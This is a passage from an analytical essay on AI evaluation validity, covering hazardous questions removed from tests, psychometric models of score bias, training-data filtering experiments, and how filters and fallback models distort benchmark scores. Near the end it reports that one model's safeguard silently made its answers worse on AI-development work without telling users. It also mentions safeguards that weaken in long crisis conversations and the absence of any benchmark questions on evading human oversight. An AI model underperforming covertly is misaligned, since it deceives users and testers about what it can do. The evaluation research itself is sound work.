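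These were also single questions, but people in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. A test of short, mild scenarios would miss that failure.

OpenAI reported results from a harder test that October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it judged that 91% of responses from an updated GPT-5 met its standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen the conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The company also set the standards and ran the test itself. Clinicians who graded responses across several kinds of sensitive conversation agreed with one another 71%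 to 77% of the time, so small differences between models on such tests may reflect who did the grading.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but test writers still face the same choice about scenarios. A scenario can make a person's intent and distress clear without practical detail about methods, which adds nothing to a test of whether a model recognises danger. Clinicians can write long, ambiguous conversations without copying those of real patients. If the test also measures whether a model gives out dangerous information, trained graders need to see its responses, but the developer needn't publish them.

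### Child sexual abuse material

The law restricts the exception for necessary material when that material is child sexual abuse imagery. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 criminalise making or possessing an indecent photograph of a child. Both laws also cover "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. A tester who asked an image model for such material and got it could therefore commit an offence while discovering that the model was dangerous. An ordinary researcher also couldn't create a set of test images and keep it private, as the makers of biology tests can with their questions.

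Testers have to infer the capability from parts they can lawfully examine. They might check whether a model produces realistic pictures of children in ordinary settings, such as a classroom, and separately check whether it produces sexual images of adults, or ask the developer whether the training data contained any. If a model has both abilities, the tester treats it as potentially able to combine them. Child-safety groups apply the same reasoning when they advise developers to keep images of children apart from adult sexual content in training data.

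This is an argument from components, like the one behind WMDP. A tester can overestimate the danger if a model has both abilities but combines them badly. More worryingly, a tester who sees no adult sexual images may conclude that the model can't make them, when a filter has merely blocked them. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download, users can run it without that filter.

Some models may also have learned from actual abuse material, so that they don't need to combine anything. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) investigated LAION-5B, a public list of billions of images that developers had used to train image models. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, and outside organisations helped confirm the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, a tiny share of the dataset,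 and the study doesn't establish how much any model learned from them. It does show that testers should examine training data as well as outputs, and that they can use fingerprints to do so without collecting the images.

Component tests also reveal little about whether a finished product would block a request for abuse imagery. Where the text of such requests is legal, a developer can run the product's filter on them with the image generator switched off. This measures how well the filter recognises requests, but not what the model would produce if the filter missed one.

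In November 2025, the British government proposed a more direct solution, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would convene experts to design safeguards for the testing, including protection for the testers.

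The proposal would have given testers a limited permission rather than a general exemption for research. They would be protected only once the provision was in force and the government had authorised them individually. Authorised testing could provide direct evidence in place of the inference from components, but only for the models tested. Everyone else would still depend on the indirect tests and on whatever the authorised testers chose to disclose.

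## How does removing items change what a score means?

Scores on the retained questions can predict how models would do on the removed ones as long as the abilities that the two sets measure rise and fall together. That may well be true across ordinary models, but the prediction can fail badly for a model that someone has altered in the hazardous area.

### A two-part model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that hazardous capability, H, has two parts. G is general ability in the field, such as a good grasp of ordinary biology. S is the hazard-specific part, meaning whatever else the hazardous work requires. Then:

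H = λG + √(1−λ²)·S

G and S are independent. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, so about two-thirds of models lie within 1 of the average. The weights give H a standard deviation of 1 too, and λ is the correlation between G and H. If λ is 0.95, the weight on S is 0.31, and S accounts for about a tenth of the variation in H.

The retained set measures only G, with some error. Its reliability, r, is the share of variation in its scores that comes from differences in G rather than from chance, such as which questions the writers chose. The retained score and H have only G in common, so the correlation between them is λ√r, which is about 0.90 if r is 0.9.

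Even a correlation that high leaves a lot of room for error. Its square is 0.812, so the retained score leaves 18.8% of the variation in H unexplained. The typical error in predicting H is the square root of 0.188, or 0.43 standard deviations. If models' scores on the removed questions had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical error would be 6.5 points, and a tester who wanted to be right 95% of the time would have to allow 13 points either way.

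Writing more harmless questions wouldn't help much. Even a perfectly reliable retained set would have a typical error of 0.31, because it would contain no information about S.

The correlation also depends on which models the tester compares. If a regulator compares only the strongest models, and their general ability has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the correlation between retained scores and H falls from 0.90 to 0.45 on the same test.

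Public benchmark data suggest that something like G explains most of the differences between models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one general factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. They could predict the rest of a model's public scores from five benchmarks, with a median error of about four points. One of the five was Humanity's Last Exam, which excludes questions about weapons. They found no evidence that the errors changed when they hid every benchmark in the same category as the one they were predicting.

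It is less clear what the general factor represents. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses tends to be a proxy for model size. If so, a high λ may mean only that larger models do better at almost everything. That helps predict the scores of the next large model trained the same way, but is less useful for a small model with unusual training.

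### Models altered in the hazardous area

Suppose a developer lowers S by 3 in one model without changing G, perhaps by carefully filtering hazardous documents from the training data. The retained score does not change, but H falls by 3 × 0.31, or about 0.94. A tester who predicts H from the retained score will overestimate it by that much on average, in addition to the usual error. On the percentage scale above, that is 14 points, more than the tester's 13-point margin.

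Raising S by 3, as specialised training might, causes an underestimate of the same size. The underestimate is more dangerous because it could lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs, while an overestimate might only lead the company to add unnecessary ones.

The tester would get little warning from data on ordinary models. If S follows a bell curve, only about one model in 740 would have a value of −3 or lower by chance, so a collection of 84 models would probably include none. Even if one altered model were in a collection of 50, the correlation would fall only from 0.90 to about 0.89. It would still describe the other 49 models accurately, but it would be a poor guide to the altered one.

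Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their prediction errors varied about 40-fold between models. Predictions were worse when they hid a model's close peers, the other models with almost the same pattern of scores. A tester could therefore distrust predictions for any model without close peers, but this check would not detect a change only in S, because the altered model would have as many close peers on the public benchmarks as before.

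Specialised training can improve one kind of performance without making a model larger. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides benchmark performance into eight skills and reports that seven of them improve with specialised training rather than size. The best models on those seven had only 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is in tension with the finding of one dominant factor. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the study's statistical technique, which tends to split a general factor into separate skills.

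Li and colleagues produced a change in the other direction when they applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, so someone who saw only the MMLU total would hardly have noticed the change.

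Scores on separate MMLU subjects were more informative, because the model kept most of its accuracy in college biology but lost much of it in introductory virology. Li and colleagues regard this as a fault in the method, because it removed harmless knowledge. For a tester it is useful, because questions near the hazardous area can reveal an alteration that a broad average hides. The two-part model describes the worst case, in which the retained set contains no trace of S. A real retained set will usually contain some, and more if its questions are close to the removed material.

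### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for the property that the altered model lacks. A test has *measurement invariance* across groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal version, from Meredith (1993):

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the test score, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Differential item functioning, which Grand and colleagues looked for between men and women, occurs when the same condition fails for a single question.

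Suppose the two groups are ordinary models and models whose developers have lowered S by 3. If a model from each group has the same hazardous capability, the altered one has more general ability on average, which makes up for its smaller S, so its expected retained score is 0.84 standard deviations higher. The retained set is therefore not invariant as a measure of H. Two models with equal general ability have the same expected score whether or not one has been filtered, so the set is still invariant as a measure of G, and the test works equally well for both groups if nobody claims that it measures hazardous capability.

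Researchers sometimes settle for a weaker property called metric invariance, which requires only that scores rise with ability at the same rate in both groups. The two groups in this example would meet that requirement, even though the altered models score higher on the retained items at the same level of H. To detect this difference, a tester would need an independent measure of H, and the obvious one is the material that reviewers removed.

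Sühr and colleagues argue that we can't assume invariance even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. They accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully, but cite evidence that rankings remain stable across tests only when the models have the same training data. That condition fails when a developer filters or adds hazardous data.

Checks for invariance are standard in psychology but still unusual in AI evaluation. The factor analyses described earlier assume that each question relates to the underlying abilities in the same way for every model, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out. According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, the classical check on single questions requires researchers to match the groups on ability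 first. That is difficult when the groups differ in the ability itself, as filtered and unfiltered models do.

### Losing the hardest questions

Removal can also hide differences between strong models that nobody has altered. Item response theory, a branch of test statistics, describes how the chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability. A common version gives each question two parameters:

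P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. The table uses a slope of 1.5 and compares a retained question of difficulty 0 with a removed question of difficulty 2.5.

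| Model's ability | Retained question (difficulty 0) | Removed question (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 67.9% |

The models of ability 2 and 3 differ by 3.6 percentage points on the retained question but by 36 points on the removed one. This is a ceiling effect, in which able models get similar scores because their scores have almost no room to rise. A developer who saw only the retained scores might conclude that the newer of these two models was barely more capable, even though it was twice as likely to answer the difficult question correctly.

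Adding questions like the retained one could make up for the loss, but a tester would need over 1,200 of them to separate these two models as reliably as 100 questions like the removed one. The retained question is better for comparing weak models, since those of ability 0 and 1 differ by 32 points on it and only 7 on the removed question. The same test can therefore work well when models are weak and become uninformative as they improve.

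*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) fits curves of this kind to real benchmarks, using versions with two, three and four parameters. The third parameter allows for guessing, which matters for a multiple-choice test like WMDP. If a model that knows nothing still has a 25% chance of answering correctly, both gaps in the example shrink by a quarter, to 2.7 and 27 points.

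*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* shows that stronger models were less likely to answer some MMLU questions correctly, possibly because those questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. The same study examined 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU designed to be harder, and found that many of the questions had become very easy. This happened without anyone removing hazardous material, so a ceiling effect on a filtered test doesn't prove that the filtering caused it.

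### Are hazardous questions harder?

Removing hazardous questions produces this kind of ceiling only if they are harder than the rest. If they are equally hard, removing them makes the test shorter and less precise, but strong models have as much room to improve as before. If they are easier, removing them raises the average difficulty.

There is little direct evidence. Li and colleagues tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, on the 122 biology questions they had withheld from WMDP as especially sensitive. Both models did about as well on these as on the published biology questions, before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP was a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge.

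The results from before unlearning are more useful for comparing the difficulty of the published and withheld questions. After unlearning, both models were close to guessing on the published questions, and a model that guesses scores about 25% whether the questions are easy or hard. Even the earlier results can't rule out a moderate difference in difficulty, because with only 122 questions, chance alone could shift a score by about eight points either way. They also can't show whether the withheld questions would separate stronger models better, since they cover just two models, which scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the published questions.

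SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5, mentioned earlier, suggest the same thing, though its tests may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to hazard.

A sensitive question can be easy, because its answer can be both useful to an attacker and widely known. But a task that requires a model to combine many steps is likely to be harder than a question about any one step, and closer to what an attacker needs to do. Replacing such tasks with single questions could therefore create a ceiling effect, even if removing a few sensitive multiple-choice questions does not.

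### Changing the weight of each topic

Removing questions can change the total score by changing how much each topic counts, even when the test still covers every topic and the removed questions are no harder than the rest. Suppose a biology test has 50 questions on virology and 50 on general laboratory methods. Reviewers remove 40 virology questions and five methods questions, leaving 10 and 45. Model A correctly answers 80% of the virology questions and 40% of the methods questions, while Model B correctly answers 40% and 60%. Assume each model does equally well on the kept and removed questions within a topic.

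Model A scores 60% on the full test and model B scores 50%. On the retained set, A scores 47% and B scores 56%, so B overtakes A although neither model has changed. Virology now makes up 18% of the total instead of half, but checking only that each topic is present would not reveal this, because some virology questions remain.

The simplest remedy is to publish a score for each topic. A tester who needs a single number can average the topic scores using the original weights, which gives A its 60% again. This average is less precise because half of it now depends on ten virology questions. The margin of error on A's total grows from about 9 points either way on the full test to about 14. The method also assumes that A does equally well on the kept and removed questions within a topic. If reviewers removed the questions A was best at, the reweighted score will be too low.

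The original weights may be arbitrary. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 on chemistry, so a simple average favours models that are good at law, though nobody has shown that knowing law is a better sign of general intelligence than knowing chemistry. For a test of hazardous capability, it would make more sense to base the weights on a threat model and give the most weight to the steps where attackers are most likely to get stuck. Test makers could set those weights before any sensitivity review and keep them no matter how many questions reviewers remove.

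In WMDP, the known removals barely affect the balance between subjects. Putting the 122 withheld questions back would raise biology's share of the benchmark from 34.7% to 36.8%. The balance between topics within biology could shift more if most of the 122 came from one or two topics.

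## How can missing coverage be detected?

To find out whether a test has lost an important topic, researchers need something to compare it with. The simplest choice is a written description of the ability being tested. They can also ask experts, look for patterns across many tests, or build a model that lacks the ability and see whether its score falls. This last method gives the strongest evidence but costs the most.

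### Mapping questions to the ability

In coverage mapping, someone assigns each test question to a part of a written account of the ability being tested, then counts the questions in each part. The biologist whose test had nothing on failed experiments could have found that gap this way in a few minutes.

The grid below does the same for WMDP's biology questions. Its rows are the attack stages that Li and colleagues published, and its columns separate knowing about a stage from carrying it out.

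| Stage | Knowing about it | Doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Several topics | Empty |
| Design | Empty (no topics listed) | Empty |
| Build | Two topics | Empty |
| Test | One topic, shared with "learn" | Empty |
| Learn | One topic, shared with "test" | Empty |
| Release | Thin (historical questions only) | Empty |

The right-hand column is empty because all the questions are multiple choice. A map depends heavily on who draws it. With only the knowledge column, five of the six cells contain questions, but with both columns, only five of the twelve do. A full cell can also mislead, since its questions may be too easy or may give away their answers.

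*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) mapped 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, to the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) listed in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The language model Gemini-2.5-Flash classified every question. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

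None of the questions tested evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research, which all matter for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned offensive hacking. The study counted more than 100,000 questions as tests of hallucination (stating false information as fact), mostly because it treated a wrong answer to any factual question as a hallucination.

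The zeros are plausible, since none of the six benchmarks was designed to test those abilities. But the expert-labelled sample is weak evidence for the zeros. A sample of 597 would be unlikely to include even one of the 17 weapons questions, so it can't show how often the classifier misses rare topics.

Some of the larger counts are hard to believe. For example, the classifier labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, even though the questions are academic and weapons were banned as a subject.

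The study also left out WMDP and benchmarks that only measure coding accuracy, and it couldn't include the confidential tests that companies commission. Its result therefore applies to popular general benchmarks, and other tests may cover the missing abilities. A map also can't show why a gap exists. Humanity's Last Exam excluded weapons on purpose, while BBQ doesn't cover them because it was designed to test social bias.

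*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding benchmark questions that test a particular use. The user describes the use in ordinary language, and a language model writes sample questions that would test it. The tool then retrieves the most similar questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks and discards the obviously irrelevant ones. A search for programming in the Go language returned far fewer questions than the same search for Python. A model's score for "programming" may therefore mostly reflect its ability in Python.

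An empty search is weak evidence that coverage is missing. An automated judge rated 89% of the top 20 results as at least partly relevant for broad topics, but only 56% for specific practical applications. The searches on broad topics also found only 42% of the questions known to belong to each topic, although Diddee and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between topics. Searching public benchmarks also can't show whether reviewers withheld the missing questions or nobody wrote them.

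### Agreement among experts

Two people may assign the same question to different parts of a map. If they work independently, researchers can measure how often they agree, but the raw percentage of agreement is misleading when a topic is rare.

Suppose two experts each decide that 10 of 100 questions concern the release stage, but they have only five of those questions in common. They agree on 90 of the 100, but they would agree on 82 on average if each had picked ten questions at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. That is too low for much confidence in the count of release questions.

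*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a study of how people score AI agents, explains that Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who judge every item. Fleiss' kappa suits panels whose members change, as long as each item gets the same number of ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a system. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban selected, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

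Experts can agree perfectly and still all overlook a missing topic. If they see only the retained questions, they may correctly judge every one relevant and never mention what is missing. Caban similarly points out that raters who score distorted material can agree on the distortion. Experts are more likely to expose a gap if each lists the necessary abilities before seeing any questions. They may still all omit the same ability, especially if they trained in the same field.

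### Patterns across tests

Factor analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. It finds tests whose scores rise and fall together across models and explains these patterns with a smaller number of underlying abilities, called factors. If virology tests form a group that ranks models differently from other biology tests, they probably measure something the other tests don't.

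This can reveal that two tests with different names measure much the same thing, but not that all the tests miss the same ability. The biologist's 40 answers likewise gave no sign of her missing topic.

Model size can obscure these patterns. To separate the effects of size and ability, Kearns combined factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict performance from size. In the combined statistical model, size influences an AI model's abilities, which influence its scores, with some measurement error. This approach fitted data from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor that had mostly tracked size. It also predicted scores on tests outside the fitted data more accurately than scaling laws alone.

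Accounting for size this way should make it easier to find an ability specific to hazardous work, provided some of the tests require that ability. The leaderboard data came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult general tasks, so they don't show whether such an ability exists.

The 2024 study *Safetywashing* raised a related worry about safety benchmarks. As Prandi and colleagues describe it, general capability and model size often explain high scores better than safety features do, so a developer could report progress on safety after merely training a larger model. This doesn't apply equally to every safety benchmark, since over-refusal seems to be separate from ability. A test of hazardous knowledge is expected to correlate somewhat with general ability, and the question is whether it measures anything else.

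Psychologists use the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to separate the effect of an ability from the effect of a test's format. They measure at least two abilities in at least two formats and compare the correlations. Here is an invented example:

| | Biology, multiple choice | Cybersecurity, multiple choice | Biology, practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, multiple choice | 0.85 | | |
| Biology, practical | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
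| Cybersecurity, practical | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The scores here seem to depend more on format than on subject, as Desai and colleagues found with real benchmarks. The two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.85, while the two biology tests correlate at only 0.50. If the tests mainly measured subject knowledge, the two biology tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with the cybersecurity tests.

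A tester could tell from this matrix that multiple-choice biology questions are a poor substitute for practical ones. But the matrix might look the same even if reviewers had removed one topic from all four tests.

### Testing models altered on purpose

Suppose a developer trains two models in the same way but filters documents about hazardous biology out of one model's training data. The filtered model should score lower than the other on a valid test of hazardous biology and about the same on tests of general ability. If its general scores are lower too, the filtering may have damaged the model as a whole. If none of its scores are lower, either the filter let too much through or the biology test doesn't measure what those documents teach.

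This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenter changes the ability directly. With factor analysis, researchers have to infer the hazard-specific part of an ability from existing differences between ordinary models.

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed experiment of this kind on language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their computing contract cost $476,000. They first had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on dual-use biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them.

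The strong filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored many of them, so only 5.0% of that stage's documents were removed. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

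The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Shortcut" questions are the 405 that three other models could all answer from the options alone, and "robust" questions are the remaining 868. In the version without options, the model rates each of the four possible answers without being shown the others.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
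| Shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Without options (1,076 questions) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Scores on hazardous topics fell while general scores barely changed, as expected if WMDP measures knowledge from the removed documents. But how little the filtered models seem to know depends heavily on the test format. The strongly filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which scores 25%, on the full multiple-choice test, but none of that advantage when tested without options.

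The version without options probably measures what the filtered models know more accurately. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the full WMDP biology test, which is higher than either filtered model's score. The robust questions don't completely solve the problem of guessing, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped a question only if all three models guessed it, so questions that two of the three could guess remain.

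Shortcut questions still have some value, though. Filtering out biology documents lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about nine on the robust questions. If the shortcuts depended only on the length or wording of the answers, filtering should have made little difference. Some shortcuts probably require enough biology to recognise an implausible option, so discarding these questions removes useful evidence along with lucky guesses.

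O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models did worse only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on extra multiple-choice questions, after filtering out the relevant biology. Both models improved by about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

The team also compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores at least as much as filtering did. But when the team trained the models further on unrelated encyclopedia articles, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions stayed low. The circuit-broken model had apparently kept much of the knowledge even when its scores were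 low. Filtering is therefore a better choice than methods applied after training for a tester who wants a model that actually lacks an ability. Filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on dual-use biology as models treated with those methods, although enough retraining may restore what a filter removed.

A low score may also not predict how a model performs when it can look things up. When the team gave the filtered models a relevant passage, they answered questions about it well. A test without such passages measures recall, so a developer who connects the model to a search engine needs a different test.

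The main weakness of *Deep Ignorance* as evidence about coverage is that its test and its filter share a source. The team built the filter's list of terms from papers that Li and colleagues had released with WMDP, including some they had used to write its questions. The fall in scores therefore shows that WMDP responds to the removal of material like its own. If Li and colleagues had overlooked an area of hazardous biology, the filter would probably have missed it too, and the results might look just as good.

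### Newer filtering experiments

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about the effects of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

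Filtering lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements and left its performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus sets but by only 0.018 on the nine sets from the family that includes influenza. If the test had left out the retroviruses, the average fall would have been about 0.07, and the same model would have looked much less affected by filtering.

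Maiwald and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost performance at little cost by training the filtered models on the missing proteins. This makes filtering less promising as a safeguard. It also strengthens the case that missing data caused the drop, because training on that data would be less likely to repair general damage to the models.

Small models are less useful for these experiments because they have less of the capability that filtering removes. On the mutation test, Maiwald and colleagues found a clear fall only in their two largest models. They report that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a similar trend in text models, where filtering reduced performance more in larger ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of a model, used models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Its experiments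 removed knowledge of Spanish, or of the biology covered in Wikipedia, and measured how well the models predicted the relevant text. The results show that the method can work on harmless subjects, but they provide little evidence about the validity of tests of dangerous ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists errors and high costs among its difficulties. If a filter misses material it should have removed, the supposedly ignorant model knows more than the tester thinks, which can make a good test look insensitive.

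A developer could look for a particular gap by filtering one topic at a time out of the training data. If they suspect that a test barely covers the release stage, for example, they could train a model without documents on that stage and confirm, with private questions on the missing topic, that it knows less. If its score on the retained questions stays the same, the gap is real. This would test the weak cell in the map directly, but it would be expensive, and none of the experiments above included it.

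### Mapping what nobody may write down

Restrictions on writing down sensitive material limit how fully it can be mapped, but headings alone can show where coverage is missing. The empty design row in the WMDP grid, for example, can be seen without writing a dangerous question. Li and colleagues could also report how many of their 122 withheld questions belonged to each stage, which would show where the losses fell without revealing any answers.

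Some topic headings are themselves too sensitive to publish, as Li and colleagues say of parts of dual-use biology. A test's makers could still report that, for example, their private map contains four restricted topics and the test covers one. Readers would have to trust the report and couldn't judge how much each topic mattered, but they would know not to treat the test as complete.

Tests on altered models need even less new writing about the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from published papers, measured its effect with existing questions, and kept the filtered documents private. Anyone can read the scores without learning hazardous biology.

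The objection is harder to answer for a danger that nobody has thought of, because no map will have a row for it and no filter will target it. It is also harder to answer for abilities that don't come from a distinct body of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small part of its training data. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Skills such as planning or persuasion probably draw on all kinds of ordinary writing, so a developer couldn't remove them cleanly to create a comparison model. This is probably also true of evading human oversight, one of the three capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions.

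## How do refusals, filters and question format distort the remaining scores?

O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, scored lower on hazardous biology because they knew less about it. A score can fall just as far when a model knows the answer but refuses to give it, or when a filter outside the model blocks the question. In a test of capability, such refusals and blocks are construct-irrelevant difficulty, because they lower the score for reasons unrelated to what the model can do.

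When a test includes sensitive questions, a model may refuse to answer some of them, so its score mixes knowledge with caution. Excluding those questions prevents these refusals, but the test then measures something narrower. Scoring rules differ mainly in which of these problems they leave in place.

### Scoring blocked questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a filter blocks 20 of them for model A. Model A gets 72 of the other 80 right. Without the filter, it might have answered anywhere from none to all of the 20 correctly, so its true score on the full test lies between 72% and 92%. Model B has no filter and gets 80 of the 100 right, including 66 of the 80 that A answered.

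| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the questions each model answered | 90% | 80% |
| Count blocked questions as wrong | 72% | 80% |
| Drop the 20 questions for both models | 90% | 82.5% |

The third rule gives the fairest comparison of the two models on the 80 questions, but it ignores the other 20. A would beat B on the whole test if it could answer at least nine of the blocked questions, but the results don't show whether it could.

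Counting blocked questions as wrong is an especially heavy penalty on a four-option test, because random guessing would get about five of the 20 questions right. A highly capable model behind a filter would therefore score lower on them than a model that guessed.

If the 20 blocked questions are the hazardous ones, the 20-point range understates the problem, because A's score on the hazardous questions could be anything from 0% to 100%. The tester would have to predict that score from the harmless questions.

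In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked language models to judge whether biological sequences were dangerous. How often a model gave a judgement depended heavily on the kind of sequence, so they concluded that a success rate based only on the answered cases didn't measure how well the models screened sequences.

### When another model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that screens questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before they reach the model. When the filter flags a question, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, counted these substitute answers towards Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's index and 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5's score on that exam was 53%, the highest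 the company had recorded.

Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46% on the exam. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it supplied about four of the 53 points, and Fable 5 supplied the other 49. On that assumption, Fable 5 might have scored anywhere from 49% to 58% without the filter. The blended 53% is a fair estimate of what a customer using this fallback would get, but it doesn't show how much Fable 5 knows.

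*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers to blocked questions were included. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every blocked question counted as a failure. The gap implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 38 points, so the filter must have blocked at least about 38% of the questions. Fable 5 must have answered at least about 89% of the remaining questions correctly.

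GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam test academic knowledge, and Humanity's Last Exam banned questions about weapons. The filter still blocked many of the questions in these tests, presumably because it responds to a question's subject as well as its danger. Removing hazardous questions can therefore narrow a test without stopping the filter from blocking the questions that remain.

The choice of rule matters much less in other subjects. Counting blocks as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over 2% of tasks on GDPval-AA, a test of practical work.

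The testers who ran Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the first group. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of what appear to be the same tasks and 24.0% of the whole test. Since GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, the tasks that Fable 5 kept were probably no easier than the rest. Any model without a filter can be used in this way to check whether the blocked questions were unusually hard.

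Different filters also make it harder to compare models. Claude Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index. Fable 5 scored 60, but an older fallback model answered many of its science questions. The one-point lead is therefore poor evidence that Opus 5 knows more.

Testers can see these substitutions if they look for them, but at its release Fable 5 also had a safeguard that, without telling the user, made it less useful for developing other advanced language models. A tester who triggered it would have seen a poor answer and marked it wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's later announcement that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 or, for API users, be refused with a reason. Anthropic revised its published description of the safeguard to match.

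### Filters that react to wording

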